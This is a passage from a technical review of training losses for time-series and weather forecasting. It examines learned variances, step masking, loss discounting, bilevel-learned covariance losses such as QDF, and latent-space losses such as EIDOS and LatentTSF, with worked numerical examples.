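The case for predicting variances is weaker if only squared error matters. MSE training had the best root mean squared error, or was statistically tied for best, on all 12 standard regression datasets tested, while β-NLL with β = 0.5 did so on seven. These are small regression problems, not time series, but they show that plain MSE is a strong baseline. β-NLL is mainly useful to people who also need uncertainty ranges.

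Seitzer and colleagues also warn that the value of β-NLL doesn't reflect the quality of the model, because the extra factor changes along with the variances. They advise monitoring the original likelihood and the root mean squared error instead.

### FengWu

In *FengWu*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) trained a weather model of the same name to forecast 189 atmospheric quantities six hours ahead on a global grid of 721 by 1,440 points. The model reaches longer ranges by taking its own forecasts as inputs. For each input, it outputs a mean and a variance for every quantity at every grid point, which makes about 196 million variances per step.

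FengWu's network computes the variances from the current weather, so they can change from one input to the next. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call this uncertainty "homoscedastic", a term for noise that is the same for every input. Because its variances depend on the input, FengWu is closer to the networks that Seitzer and colleagues studied than to those of Kendall and colleagues.

FengWu's developers wanted to avoid setting the loss weights by hand, which GraphCast's developers had done for each variable and pressure level. In forecasts for 2018, a year kept out of training, FengWu beat GraphCast on 80% of 880 reported targets. At ten days, its root mean squared error for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard test of large-scale forecasts, was 11% lower than GraphCast's.

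These are held-out errors under a fixed metric, so they show that a forecaster trained with learned weights can be excellent. The comparison can't show how much the weights contributed, because FengWu also has a different architecture and a training method that replays its earlier forecasts. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) notes that a version of FengWu, trained further on recent weather analyses, has since gone into operational use.

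Learned variances don't remove the smoothing that MSE causes. *Accurate and Efficient Hybrid-Ensemble Atmospheric Data Assimilation in Latent Space* (2026) reports that the original FengWu's forecasts become increasingly blurred at long range. This is expected, because predicting the mean still minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. The global scores don't show whether the backbone learned less about fast-developing storms, where a high predicted variance would reduce the gradient.

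### Dropping time steps

Some methods give part of the training data a weight of zero. *Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses two rules to choose a changing subset of time steps separately for each channel, and computes MSE only on that subset.

One rule measures uncertainty by how much the backbone's errors vary. Because training windows overlap, the backbone forecasts the same hour many times, and the method drops the hours where its recent errors vary most. If the backbone always misses an hour by 5, its errors for that hour don't vary, so this rule keeps the hour.

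The other rule looks for anomalies. It first trains a simple linear forecaster, then subtracts that forecaster's absolute error from the backbone's at each step and drops the steps with the lowest differences. Suppose the backbone is off by 3 at two steps, while the linear forecaster is off by 1 at the first and 5 at the second. The differences are 2 and −2. The method keeps the first step, because a better forecast is known to exist, and drops the second as a probable anomaly.

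But a linear forecaster is a weak test of what a neural network could learn. It has large errors on steps that follow a nonlinear pattern, so those steps are likely to drop out as soon as the backbone does better than the linear model. If the backbone then gets worse on them, the difference rises and they can return, which limits the damage.

Anyone implementing this should check how the code combines the two rules. The published formula joins the masks with a logical OR, where 1 means "keep", so it drops a step only if both rules reject it. The recommended setting for the exchange-rate dataset uses a 90% anomaly mask and no uncertainty mask. If a missing mask means "keep everything", the formula would drop nothing under that setting, so the experiments probably dropped steps that either rule rejected.

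The masks apply only during training, so the test error includes every step. Across six backbones, eight datasets and four horizons, test MSE fell in nearly all 192 combinations and was unchanged to three decimals in the rest. The average reduction was 37.4% for Informer, an older model that overfits badly, and 4.3% for TimeMixer. Dropping steps at random didn't help. On ETTm2, iTransformer had a test MSE of 0.273 with no mask, 0.274 with a random mask and 0.257 with the chosen mask.

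This is good evidence that ignoring some training errors can improve overall forecast accuracy. The size of the gain is less certain because the masked versions had their masking ratios tuned, while the other settings stayed at the baselines' values.

The method can also do serious harm. *Selective Learning* includes a test on synthetic data made only of trends and regular cycles, with no noise to remove.

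| Share dropped as uncertain | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0295 | 0.0838 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0791 |
| 10% | 0.1569 | 0.0848 |
| 20% | 0.1640 | 0.1004 |

Dropping 10% of the steps multiplied the MSE by more than five but barely changed the MAE. Errors must therefore have become very large at a few steps, as we'd expect if the backbone had stopped learning those steps. The anomaly rule did almost no harm on the same data.

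The practical concern is that the masks may remove rare extreme events, because these are hard to forecast and look like anomalies. *Selective Learning* acknowledges this risk and recommends further training after deployment where such events matter.

### Discounting instead of dropping

*Amortized Predictability-aware Training Framework for Time Series Forecasting and Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces APTF, which keeps every training window but gives less weight to the ones the model forecasts badly. APTF sorts the windows in each batch by loss and divides them into nine groups. The group with the lowest losses gets a weight of 1. Each later group gets 0.125 less than the one before, down to 0.125 for the eighth, and the ninth gets 0.0625.

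Every two epochs, APTF adds another grouping that has one fewer group and omits the highest weight, then combines its loss with the losses from earlier groupings. APTF discounts more windows as training goes on because a network tends to learn regular patterns first and memorize noise later, so a low loss late in training is weaker evidence that a window is predictable. The full version trains a second network alongside the backbone, and each helps determine which windows the other discounts, which roughly doubles the computation.

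The weights follow a fixed rule with no trainable parameters, but they still respond to the backbone's errors in the same direction as joint training. Keeping the smallest weight above zero provides some protection, because it limits how far the average error in a batch can exceed the weighted average. With a single grouping into equal groups, the average error can be at most 16 times the weighted average.

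On eight standard long-horizon datasets, average test error (MSE and MAE combined) fell by between 2.0% (PatchTST) and 13.1% (Informer). Zhang and colleagues also forecast investment fund sales, which are much noisier, and error fell by between 1.8% and 9.8%.

Discarding hard cases altogether can increase forecast error, as it did on the fund data. Zhang and colleagues compared APTF with Co-teaching, which drops the windows with the highest losses. For TimeMixer on one group of funds, total absolute error was 89.96% of total sales with ordinary training, 87.91% with APTF, and 100.23% with Co-teaching at its lowest discard rate and 102.97% at its highest. On ETTh1, however, Co-teaching did slightly better than ordinary training, so the effect of dropping windows depends on the dataset.

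They also tried Barron's robust loss with learned parameters on the electricity data. It did worse than ordinary training for four of six backbones and only slightly better for the other two, while APTF improved all six. A fixed rule for discounting large errors worked better here than learning how much to discount them by gradient descent.

Neither the size of a loss nor its rank can distinguish a random spike from an important event that the backbone hasn't learned. For the fund sales, the improvement in total error suggests that APTF didn't sacrifice accuracy on large sales overall, because errors on those sales make up much of the total. But a seller who mainly needs to anticipate the few busiest days should ask for the error on those days separately.

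## Training the loss on data held back from the forecaster

Uncertainty weighting and APTF rate a training case by the backbone's current error on it. Bilevel training instead uses gradients to approximate the held-out trials described earlier. It trains the backbone with the current loss, tests the forecasts on other data, and adjusts the loss module so that the next round of training produces better forecasts on that data. QDF, a recent forecasting method of this kind, scores the test forecasts with the learned loss itself, which brings back part of the problem with joint training.

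### Two loops and a gradient with two parts

In symbols, the problem is

$$\min_{\phi}\; M\big(\theta^*(\phi);\,D_{\text{out}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,L_\phi(\theta;\,D_{\text{in}}).$$

The inner loop trains the backbone's parameters $\theta$ on the data $D_{\text{in}}$ and keeps the loss module's parameters $\phi$ fixed. The outer loop changes $\phi$ to lower $M$, the score on the held-back data $D_{\text{out}}$.

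Training the backbone to completion for every small change in $\phi$ would cost far too much. Most methods instead take one or a few inner steps,

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta;\,D_{\text{in}}),$$

and score $\theta'$. Because $\phi$ helped determine the step, $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$. A program can differentiate through the step to work out how a slightly different loss would have changed the forecasts.

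If the score contains $\phi$ as well, its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dM_\phi}{d\phi}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial M_\phi}{\partial \phi}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial M_\phi}{\partial \theta'}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct part is the change in the score when the measure changes but the forecasts don't. The indirect part is the change that comes from training a different backbone. If the score is a fixed metric, the direct part is zero, so $\phi$ can lower the score only by changing the forecasts.

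For example, suppose a very limited backbone forecasts the same number for two different hours. The readings for those hours are 24 and 30 in the inner data, and 26 and 32 in the held-back data. The inner loss puts a weight $w$ on the squared error in the first hour and $1-w$ on the second, so training gives the forecast $24w + 30(1-w) = 30 - 6w$. With $w = 0.5$, the forecast is 27, which misses the held-back readings by 1 and 5, for an MSE of 13.

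If plain MSE is the score on the held-back data, raising $w$ only lowers the forecast and makes it worse, so the outer loop reduces $w$ to 1/6. The forecast is then 29 and the MSE is 9, the lowest possible for a single-number forecast.

If the weighted loss also scores the held-back data, moving weight to the first hour replaces a squared error of 25 with a squared error of 1, so the direct part pushes $w$ up. The direct and indirect parts cancel at $w = 0.5$, but this point is a maximum of the outer loss, $4 + 36w - 36w^2$, so even a tiny disturbance sends $w$ to 0 or 1. The outer loss is 4 at both ends, although the resulting forecasts are very different.

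| Score on held-back data | Part of the gradient used | Final $w$ | Forecast | Outer loss | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | 0.5 | 27 | 13 | 13 |
| Plain MSE | Indirect | 1/6 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| Weighted loss | Both | 0 or 1 | 30 or 24 | 4 | 10 or 34 |
| Weighted loss | Direct only | 1 | 24 | 4 | 34 |
| Weighted loss | Indirect only | 0 | 30 | 4 | 10 |

With the weighted loss as the score, the outer loss fell from 13 to 4 on data the backbone had never seen, while the MSE on the same data could rise to 34. Using only the indirect part removes the reward for changing the measure and helps in this example, but it still scores the forecasts with weights that nobody chose.

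### QDF, step by step

*Quadratic Direct Forecast for Training Multi-Step Time-Series Forecast Models*, which ICLR published in 2026, trains the backbone with the covariance-weighted loss $e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e$ and learns the matrix $\Sigma$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set $\Sigma$ to the identity matrix, which makes the loss a plain sum of squared errors.
2. Cut the training stretch chronologically into $K$ subsets, and divide each subset into an inner and an outer part.
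3. On the inner part, keep $\Sigma$ fixed and take $N_{\text{in}}$ gradient steps on the backbone.
4. On the outer part, compute the same loss for the updated backbone and take one gradient step on $\Sigma$.
5. Go on to the next subset with the new $\Sigma$. Repeat the whole round until $\Sigma$ hardly changes or a preset number of rounds is over.
6. Freeze $\Sigma$ and train the backbone on the entire training stretch.

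An arbitrary gradient step could turn $\Sigma$ into something that isn't a covariance matrix, for instance one with a negative variance. The triangular construction mentioned earlier, $\Sigma = CC^\top$, prevents this. It is called the Cholesky form, and QDF trains the entries of $C$ instead of those of $\Sigma$. For two hours,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{gives}\quad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

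Entries below the diagonal can take any value, and a softplus function keeps the diagonal entries positive. This guarantees that the matrix has full rank, so the mean remains the best forecast if the backbone is flexible enough.

Step 6 is a strong safeguard because it keeps the loss fixed while the final backbone trains, so the loss curve measures the same thing throughout. The validation and test stretches aren't used to learn $\Sigma$. However, the final backbone trains on both the inner and outer parts, so the outer loss from step 4 isn't a held-out error for the finished model.

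The published algorithm doesn't specify whether the backbone starts step 6 from fresh weights. Anyone reproducing the method should use fresh weights, because otherwise the QDF backbone gets more updates than the MSE baseline.

### The missing determinant

QDF's loss comes from the Gaussian likelihood. If the errors have covariance $\Sigma$ over a horizon of $T$ steps, the negative log-likelihood is

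$$\tfrac12\big(T\log 2\pi + \log|\Sigma| + e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e\big).$$

The derivation drops every term that doesn't contain the forecast, including $\log|\Sigma|$, the logarithm of the determinant. This is correct for updating the backbone, because those terms don't affect its gradient. But step 4 minimizes the remaining terms over $\Sigma$, and dropping $\log|\Sigma|$ changes the result of that minimization.

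Setting $\Sigma = 10I$ divides every squared error by ten, so the loss falls tenfold with no change in the forecasts. On ECL, the electricity data, a backbone trained with MSE has a test MSE of 0.143 over 96 hours. That gives a loss of $96 \times 0.143 = 13.7$ with $\Sigma = I$, and 1.37 with $\Sigma = 10I$. Restoring the log-determinant term would add $96 \ln 10 = 221$ to the second figure. With that term included, the multiple of the identity that minimizes the loss is $0.143I$, where the variance equals the test MSE. The log-determinant term serves the same purpose as the logarithmic penalty in uncertainty weighting.

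Replacing $\Sigma$ with $10\Sigma$ also doesn't change the minimizer of the inner loss. The bilevel problem, as QDF's paper defines it, therefore has no solution, because scaling up any $\Sigma$ lowers the outer loss. The paper plots the losses in both procedures to show that they converge. A falling curve for the learned outer loss is weak evidence of convergence, because it would also fall if $\Sigma$ were only growing in scale.

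Two repairs take little work. The first is to add the log-determinant to the outer loss, which moves $\Sigma$ towards the covariance of the held-back errors. In Cholesky form the log-determinant is twice the sum of the logarithms of $C$'s diagonal entries, so this takes one line of code. The second is to score the updated backbone with plain MSE in the outer loop and differentiate through the inner step. This moves $\Sigma$ towards whatever matrix trains a better backbone, which is closer to QDF's stated purpose.

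### Which part of the gradient does QDF use?

The paper gives two accounts of step 4. In the main text, the gradient reaches $\Sigma$ through the updated backbone and is not taken with respect to $\Sigma$ directly, so it would include only the indirect part. In the appendix on running time, the outer update computes the loss with the backbone held fixed, which would leave only the direct part.

The published timings fit the appendix better. At a horizon of 96, the backward pass takes 1.144 milliseconds for an inner update and 0.967 for an outer one, and the outer pass is faster at all eight horizons tested. If the outer pass differentiated through the backbone's update, it should take longer than the inner pass, because it would need second derivatives. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the benchmark may have timed only the loss calculation, or a simplified version of the update.

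The paper also reports that going from no inner updates to one improves accuracy significantly, and that further updates add little. This doesn't show which part QDF uses, because one inner step should help in either case. With no inner update, the backbone doesn't depend on $\Sigma$, so the indirect part is zero. If QDF used only that part, $\Sigma$ would then stay at the identity and the method would be plain MSE training. If it used only the direct part, $\Sigma$ would reflect the errors of a backbone that hadn't yet been updated.

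The released code is the definitive record of how $\Sigma$ is trained, and the inner step is the part to check. An ordinary PyTorch optimizer step does not track how the updated backbone depends on $\Sigma$, so the outer gradient contains only the direct part. Keeping that dependence requires explicit code, typically setting `create_graph=True` when computing the inner gradient. The outer gradient then contains both parts unless the code also treats $\Sigma$ as a constant in the outer loss.

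The direct part alone would still produce a sensible matrix, which may be why the method works. Let $S$ be the average of $ee^\top$ over the outer windows, which is the covariance of the held-back errors if they average zero. The direct gradient is $-\Sigma^{-1}S\,\Sigma^{-1}$. At the identity this is just $-S$, so a small step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\Sigma = I + \eta S .$$

(The Cholesky form changes the relative sizes of the diagonal and off-diagonal entries, but not their signs.) That is the identity matrix moved slightly towards the covariance implied by the likelihood.

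The ratio between weights also stays reasonable if the updates continue. Suppose two hours have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, and the forecasts don't change. Each diagonal entry $c$ of $C$ grows at a rate proportional to the variance divided by $c^3$. Both weights shrink towards zero, which is the free fall in the loss, but their ratio settles at 2 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 under the full likelihood. The softmax weights in the earlier example went to 1 and 0, which is far worse.

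The shrinking scale has little effect after that, because QDF's final training uses Adam. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a loss ten times smaller gives almost the same updates. On this reading, though, QDF estimates an error covariance and then freezes it, much like feasible generalized least squares, and the outer loop would not test whether the matrix trains a better forecaster.

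### How much the learned matrix gains

The table gives test MSE averaged over horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, with TQNet, a recent transformer model, as the backbone.

| Training loss | ETTm1 | ETTh1 | ECL | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.376 | 0.449 | 0.175 | 0.246 |
| QDF, diagonal entries only | 0.375 | 0.443 | 0.166 | 0.244 |
| QDF, diagonal fixed at 1 | 0.372 | 0.442 | 0.166 | 0.245 |
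| QDF, full matrix | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Time-o1 (frozen) | 0.372 | 0.437 | 0.167 | 0.245 |
| FreDF (frozen) | 0.375 | 0.432 | 0.168 | 0.244 |

The gain on ECL held up over five random seeds, with averages of 0.165 for QDF and 0.175 for MSE and standard deviations of at most 0.001. The gain on Weather is less convincing, because the five-seed averages were 0.244 for QDF and 0.246 for MSE, a difference half as large as the one in the table, and the two were equal at a horizon of 96. The paper reports no repeated seeds for ETTm1, where the gain is 0.005.

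The version that fixes the diagonal of $\Sigma$ at 1 is the most informative for judging drift, because $\Sigma$ can't become $10I$. Its eigenvalues are positive and add up to $T$, so none can exceed $T$, and the loss can't fall below the sum of squared errors divided by $T$, which is the MSE. This version still reached 0.166 on ECL, so free scaling can't be what produces the gain.

The version that learns only the diagonal also reached 0.166, so learning either half of the matrix alone gives nine-tenths of the full improvement. Perhaps both halves correct for the same property of the data, or perhaps something common to both runs helps, such as tuning QDF's own settings on validation data. A run that learned only a single overall scale, with everything else unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

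The frozen losses in the last two rows weaken the case for bilevel training. They need no outer loop, and the better of the two was within 0.002 of QDF on all four datasets. With PDF, a different transformer backbone, QDF's advantage over the better frozen loss was 0.005 on ETTm1 and on Weather, 0.001 on ETTh1 and zero on ECL. How the matrix is learned also seems to matter little. Four established meta-learning algorithms gave test MSEs between 0.204 and 0.206 on ECL at 720 hours, compared with 0.202 for QDF's procedure and 0.218 for training with MSE.

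Despite the earlier warnings about blind directions, missing rank evidently doesn't always reduce forecast accuracy. In one QDF experiment, the rank of $\Sigma^{-1}$ was reduced to a fifth of its full value, which should make the loss ignore four-fifths of the possible error patterns. On ETTm1, TQNet's test MSE rose only from 0.371 to 0.373, and PDF's fell from 0.381 to 0.378. A likely reason is that the ignored patterns are mostly fast fluctuations that a backbone seldom produces and can hardly predict. It would be risky to rely on this with other data.

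### Scoring the held-back data with a fixed metric

*Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) puts almost no restrictions on its loss module and controls it through the outer metric. The module is a neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units. In regression, it takes a prediction and the true value and outputs the loss.

ML³ starts each round with a new, randomly initialized model. The model takes one gradient step on the learned loss, and then an ordinary task loss, such as MSE, scores the updated model. The loss network's parameters receive a gradient only through that update. After enough rounds, ML³ freezes the loss network and trains new models on it alone.

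The MSE formula contains no trainable parameters, so the gradient has no direct part. Adding 100 to every output of the loss network would change neither the model's update nor the task loss, and dividing every output by ten would only make the model's step smaller. Lowering the network's output therefore does not in itself reduce the task loss. The output doesn't measure accuracy either, so only the task loss is worth plotting.

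ML³'s published algorithm computes the task loss on the same examples the model has just trained on, so it has a fixed metric but no held-back data, the opposite of QDF. Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, used a related method to test whether the choice of data matters on two small tabular regression problems. On the diabetes problem, learning the loss on validation data gave a test MSE of 0.0420, and learning it on training data gave 0.0468. Plain MSE training gave 0.0432, so learning the loss on training data was worse than not learning it at all. On the crime-rate problem, the choice made almost no difference (0.0265 against 0.0267).

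A fixed outer metric can be a measured outcome instead of a formula. *Metric meta-learning in deep learning models for intent-based networking* (Collet, 2024) studies forecasts for managing communication networks, where an operator must allocate resources before the demand arrives. The operator can measure the profit afterwards but often can't write down in advance how it depends on the decision. Collet's model learns this relation in a separate block, which then serves as the loss for training the predictor. The predictor outputs the decision instead of a traffic forecast.

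The block can't change the profit that the operator measures, so that measurement can serve as the fixed metric. But the block still has to estimate the cost of decisions that nobody has tried, and the predictor may move towards one whose cost the block underestimates. The error would show up only when someone acts on that decision and measures the result. MSE is no longer a fair test of such a system, because if running out of capacity costs more than having some to spare, the best decision is above the mean demand.

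### Short look-ahead and hidden learning rates

When the outer loop uses a fixed metric on held-back data, it trains the loss to improve forecast accuracy, but usually only over the next few training steps. The best loss for one step may be a poor choice for a whole run.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, starting at 0, and observes values scattered around 5 with a noise variance of 4. Each update moves the parameter a fraction $a$ of the way to the latest observation. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies $a$ by the same constant, so a learned loss can set $a$ freely. After one step, the expected squared distance from 5 is

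$$25(1-a)^2 + 4a^2,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0.86$. An outer loop that looks one step ahead would choose this value, and for good reason, because the distance is 3.4 against 20.3 with $a = 0.1$.

The learned loss has learned only a learning rate, however, and the rate chosen for one step does badly in a long run because the parameter keeps moving toward the latest noisy observation. The expected squared distance settles at $4a/(2-a)$, which is 3.0 with the one-step choice of $a = 0.86$ and 0.2 with $a = 0.1$, so the one-step choice is about fourteen times worse.

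Raymond ran experiments on both problems. The table gives ten-run averages of test MSE for the regression tasks and of the error rate for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the third column, the outer loop keeps updating the loss after every step of the backbone's training. In the last column, the same procedure adjusts only the learning rate and keeps the ordinary loss.

| Task | Ordinary loss | ML³, then frozen | Loss updated throughout | Learned learning rate |
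|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0432 | 0.0430 | 0.0420 | 0.0463 |
| California housing | 0.0157 | 0.0276 | 0.0151 | 0.0154 |
| CIFAR-10 (AllCNN-C network) | 0.1030 | 0.1015 | 0.0835 | 0.0656 |

On the California housing data, the loss that ML³ had trained on single steps from random starting points raised the error by 76%. Updating the loss throughout training removed the problem. Taking more steps from each starting point didn't help much. On CIFAR-10, going from one inner step to 20 lowered ML³'s error rate only from 0.1015 to 0.0974. Adding more steps soon becomes impractical because the computer has to store every intermediate one.

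Updating the loss throughout training takes much longer. The CIFAR-10 network took 5.5 hours to train instead of 1.4, and a larger network on a harder image dataset took 50 hours instead of 9. The loss also keeps changing during the final run, whereas QDF freezes it as a safeguard, so loss values from different points in the run are not comparable. Raymond observed that the learned loss often flattened once the backbone had converged. Because the outer metric is fixed and uses validation data, this flattening can act as early stopping, which Raymond considers beneficial. Under joint training, it would be a sign of collapse.

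The last column shows why the choice of baseline matters. Learning only the learning rate beat learning the whole loss by a wide margin on CIFAR-10, and also beat it on two other image tasks. The learned loss won on the other nine of the 12 tasks, including all three regression problems. In a separate test, Raymond varied the learning rate used with the ordinary loss. When the rate was too small, the learned loss had an artificially large advantage because it made up for the bad setting. With a nearly optimal rate, the advantage was smaller but did not disappear.

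Anyone who claims a gain from a learned loss should therefore tune the baseline's learning rate just as thoroughly. QDF is less exposed to this problem than most learned losses, because Adam cancels the overall scale of QDF's matrix and its developers chose learning rates on validation data.

### Too little held-back data, or the wrong period

A loss module with many parameters can overfit the outer data. At a horizon of 720 steps, QDF's matrix has 259,560 free entries. ETTh1 has 8,545 hourly training windows, so with three subsets, each subset covers about 2,850 hours, or roughly four non-overlapping horizons, before QDF divides it into inner and outer parts. The dataset's seven channels add some information, but neighboring windows overlap almost completely.

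Despite this, QDF's largest gain on ETTh1 is at this horizon, where test MSE falls from 0.507 to 0.466. Starting at the identity and moving only a short way probably constrains the matrix strongly. QDF performed best with three subsets, and its developers attribute the weaker results with more subsets to the small samples in each. A designer with less data could restrict the matrix further, for example by letting the correlation between two hours depend only on how far apart they are.

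The outer data can also be unrepresentative. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, who propose the LEAF framework for forecasting series whose behavior changes, distinguish long-term changes from sudden short-term ones. Either kind can skew the loss that the outer loop learns.

Suppose the errors at three successive hours are independent with a variance of 1, but between the inner and outer periods demand rises by 2 at every hour. The backbone hasn't seen the rise, so all its errors shift in the same direction. The average of $ee^\top$ becomes

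$$S = I + 4\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. For an error that is the same at all three hours, the variance is now 13 instead of 1. A loss that used $S$ as its covariance would count such an error at one-thirteenth of its former weight. The backbone would then get much weaker gradients for correcting the overall level of its forecasts.

If demand often jumps like this without warning, the lower weight is right, because nobody could have forecast the level. If the rise happened once and the training stretch includes plenty of data from after the rise, the backbone could have learned the new level, and the lower weight slows that learning. Updating the matrix on several periods in turn, as QDF does, reduces the influence of any one jump.

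QDF uses the same matrix for every input, which its developers list as a limitation. They suggest a network that computes a different matrix for each history window. Such a matrix could adapt to calm and volatile periods, but the network would have even more parameters to fit on the same small outer parts. Before trying it, a designer should learn the fixed matrix separately on two or three periods and compare the results. If they differ a lot, the outer data are either too few or too changeable to support the network.

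## Losses computed in a learned representation

QDF's matrix and CP Loss's filter both act on the forecast error. Some designs pass the observed future through a trainable encoder instead, and train the model to predict the encoder's output, a list of numbers called an encoding or latent representation. They never compute the forecast error. This design is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It is appealing because the encoder can leave out unpredictable noise, but the encoder can also lower the loss by leaving out everything else in the observed future, including what the model could have predicted.

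### A constant encoding

A one-number encoder is enough to show the problem. Take a series in which each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, rescaled to a variance of 1. Let $x$ be the last known value and $y$ the next one. The encoder multiplies every value by $a$, and the predictor multiplies the encoded history by $b$. The average latent loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b\,a x - a y)^2\big] = a^2\,(b^2 - 1.6\,b + 1).$$

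The best $b$ is 0.8, which leaves a latent loss of $0.36a^2$. Dividing the prediction by $a$ gives the forecast $0.8x$, with an MSE of 0.36. Shrinking $a$ from 1 to 0.1 divides the latent loss by 100 but doesn't change this forecast. At $a = 0$ the loss is zero, but every future has the same encoding, so nobody can recover $y$ from it.

Larger encoders can fail in the same way. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that if the encoder outputs the same constant for every observation, a predictor that always outputs that constant has zero error. This is called representation collapse. Some designs use cosine similarity to compare only the directions of the predicted and encoded vectors, so shrinking the vectors doesn't lower the loss, but a constant output still gets a perfect score.

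### The EIDOS experiment

The most informative test in forecasting comes from Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EIDOS*, who released it in February 2026. EIDOS is a small transformer, pretrained on many kinds of series, that forecasts 64 values at a time. Its training combines three losses:

- The forecasting loss, with a weight of 1, is an ordinary quantile loss on the future values.
- The latent loss, with a weight of 0.1, is the negative cosine similarity between the backbone's output and a target vector. A small network called the aggregator computes the target from the embeddings of the next 64 values. A stop-gradient makes the program treat the target as a constant when it computes gradients.
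- The grounding loss, also with a weight of 0.1, measures how well a frozen copy of the forecasting head can reproduce the 64 observed values from the target vector.

The table gives results on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. MASE is the absolute error relative to that of a simple seasonal forecast, and CRPS scores the whole predicted distribution. Lower is better for both.

| Training losses | MASE, short horizons | MASE, medium | MASE, long | MASE, overall | CRPS, overall |
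|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting only | 0.7290 | 0.8032 | 0.8408 | 0.7678 | 0.5597 |
| Forecasting and latent | 0.7314 | 0.8058 | 0.8307 | 0.7678 | 0.5570 |
| All three | 0.7238 | 0.7859 | 0.8198 | 0.7569 | 0.5470 |

Adding only the latent loss left overall MASE unchanged, improving forecasts at long horizons but making them slightly worse at the others. Adding both the latent loss and grounding reduced MASE by 1.4% and CRPS by 2.3%.

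These gains are about as large as the differences between model sizes, which follow no clear trend. A version of EIDOS with twice as many layers and all three losses had a CRPS of 0.5591, almost the same as the small model without the latent loss. If the differences between sizes are chance variation between training runs, the gain from grounding could be too. Finding out would require repeated runs of each variant.

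The comparison also lacks a variant with grounding but no latent loss. Grounding trains the embedding layer that the backbone uses, so it might improve forecasts without any latent prediction.

### Did the ungrounded version collapse?

Without grounding, the latent loss settled much lower, but the forecasts were worse. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of collapse, with the predictor and aggregator converging on a nearly constant vector. That may have happened, but the loss curve is weak evidence for it.

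In the published algorithm, the stop-gradient keeps the latent loss from training the aggregator, so only the grounding loss trains it. If the code matches the algorithm, the ungrounded variant's aggregator keeps its random starting weights and can't learn to output a constant. But training still changes the embedding layer that feeds the aggregator, because that layer also feeds the backbone, and this change could make the targets more alike.

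The lower loss without grounding also has a simpler explanation. Grounding forces the target vector to carry enough detail to reproduce 64 observed values, including their noise. No backbone can predict that noise, so the latent loss should settle higher with grounding even if the ungrounded variant did not collapse.

The backbone's output can't have become constant. The forecasting head takes that output as its input, so a constant would have made the forecasts independent of the history, but they were as accurate as those of the model with no latent loss. A cosine similarity close to 1 is consistent with this. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet a linear head can easily map them to different forecasts.

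Measuring how much the target vectors differ from one future to another would answer the question directly. Even without that measurement, the experiment shows that the latent loss would have been the wrong score for choosing between the two variants, because the one with the lower latent loss made worse forecasts.

### Freezing the encoder

The most reliable way to keep an encoder from collapsing is to freeze it before training the forecaster. *From Observations to States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method called LatentTSF. The method first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that encode and decode the channel values at each time step. It then freezes both networks and trains a backbone to predict future encodings from past ones. The frozen decoder turns these predictions into forecasts. The backbone's training loss combines squared error and cosine similarity,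 both computed on the encodings.

Their proof that a constant prediction can't be optimal concerns the cosine term and assumes that the encodings don't all lie on one ray from the origin. A constant would score perfectly on encodings that did, since those differ only in length. They argue that a useful autoencoder won't produce such encodings, and they check its effective rank (roughly the number of directions in which the encodings vary), which was 3.4 on ETTh1 and 34.9 on Electricity.

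The condition can fail for a single channel. If the encoder multiplies a building's load by a positive number, the encodings of 24 and 30 kilowatts point the same way, and the cosine term can't distinguish them. An autoencoder can still reconstruct both values perfectly from the lengths of their encodings. Only the squared-error term then trains the forecast.

Even with a frozen encoder, the loss may be lowest at the wrong forecast. Suppose the encoder has in effect learned to take logarithms, and demand will be 10 or 40 with equal probability. The expected squared error on the encodings is lowest at the mean logarithm, which decodes to 20, while the mean demand is 25.

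LatentTSF lowered average test MSE in 35 of 36 combinations of backbone and dataset. The exception was DLinear on Traffic, where MSE rose from 0.525 to 0.552. But some of the baselines look weak. On Electricity, PatchTST trained on the observations had an MSE of 0.389, and LatentTSF's best result with any backbone was 0.182. In the QDF experiments, TQNet reached 0.175 on the same records with plain MSE training, though the settings differ.

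Yang, Hu and colleagues also tried training the encoder and decoder along with the backbone, with an added MSE loss on the decoded forecasts. The table gives the results for iTransformer on Electricity.

| Encoder and decoder | MSE loss on decoded forecasts | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, both frozen | No | 0.194 |
| Pretrained, both frozen | Yes | 0.352 |
| Pretrained, one or both trained further | Yes | 0.297 to 0.457 |
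| Random, both frozen | Yes | 0.372 |

Yang, Hu and colleagues conclude that a frozen autoencoder works best, which is true of the first row. But most of the damage came from the added loss, before they unfroze anything. With that loss in place, gentle further training of the encoder and decoder improved the result. On ETTh1 the added loss did similar harm (0.660 against 0.441), and further training didn't help. So these results are weak evidence about whether a trainable encoder collapses. It is also unclear why adding the fixed metric to the training loss made that metric much worse. Yang, Hu and colleagues suspect that the frozen decoder amplifies small latent errors and makes the gradients noisy.

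### Stopping the gradient

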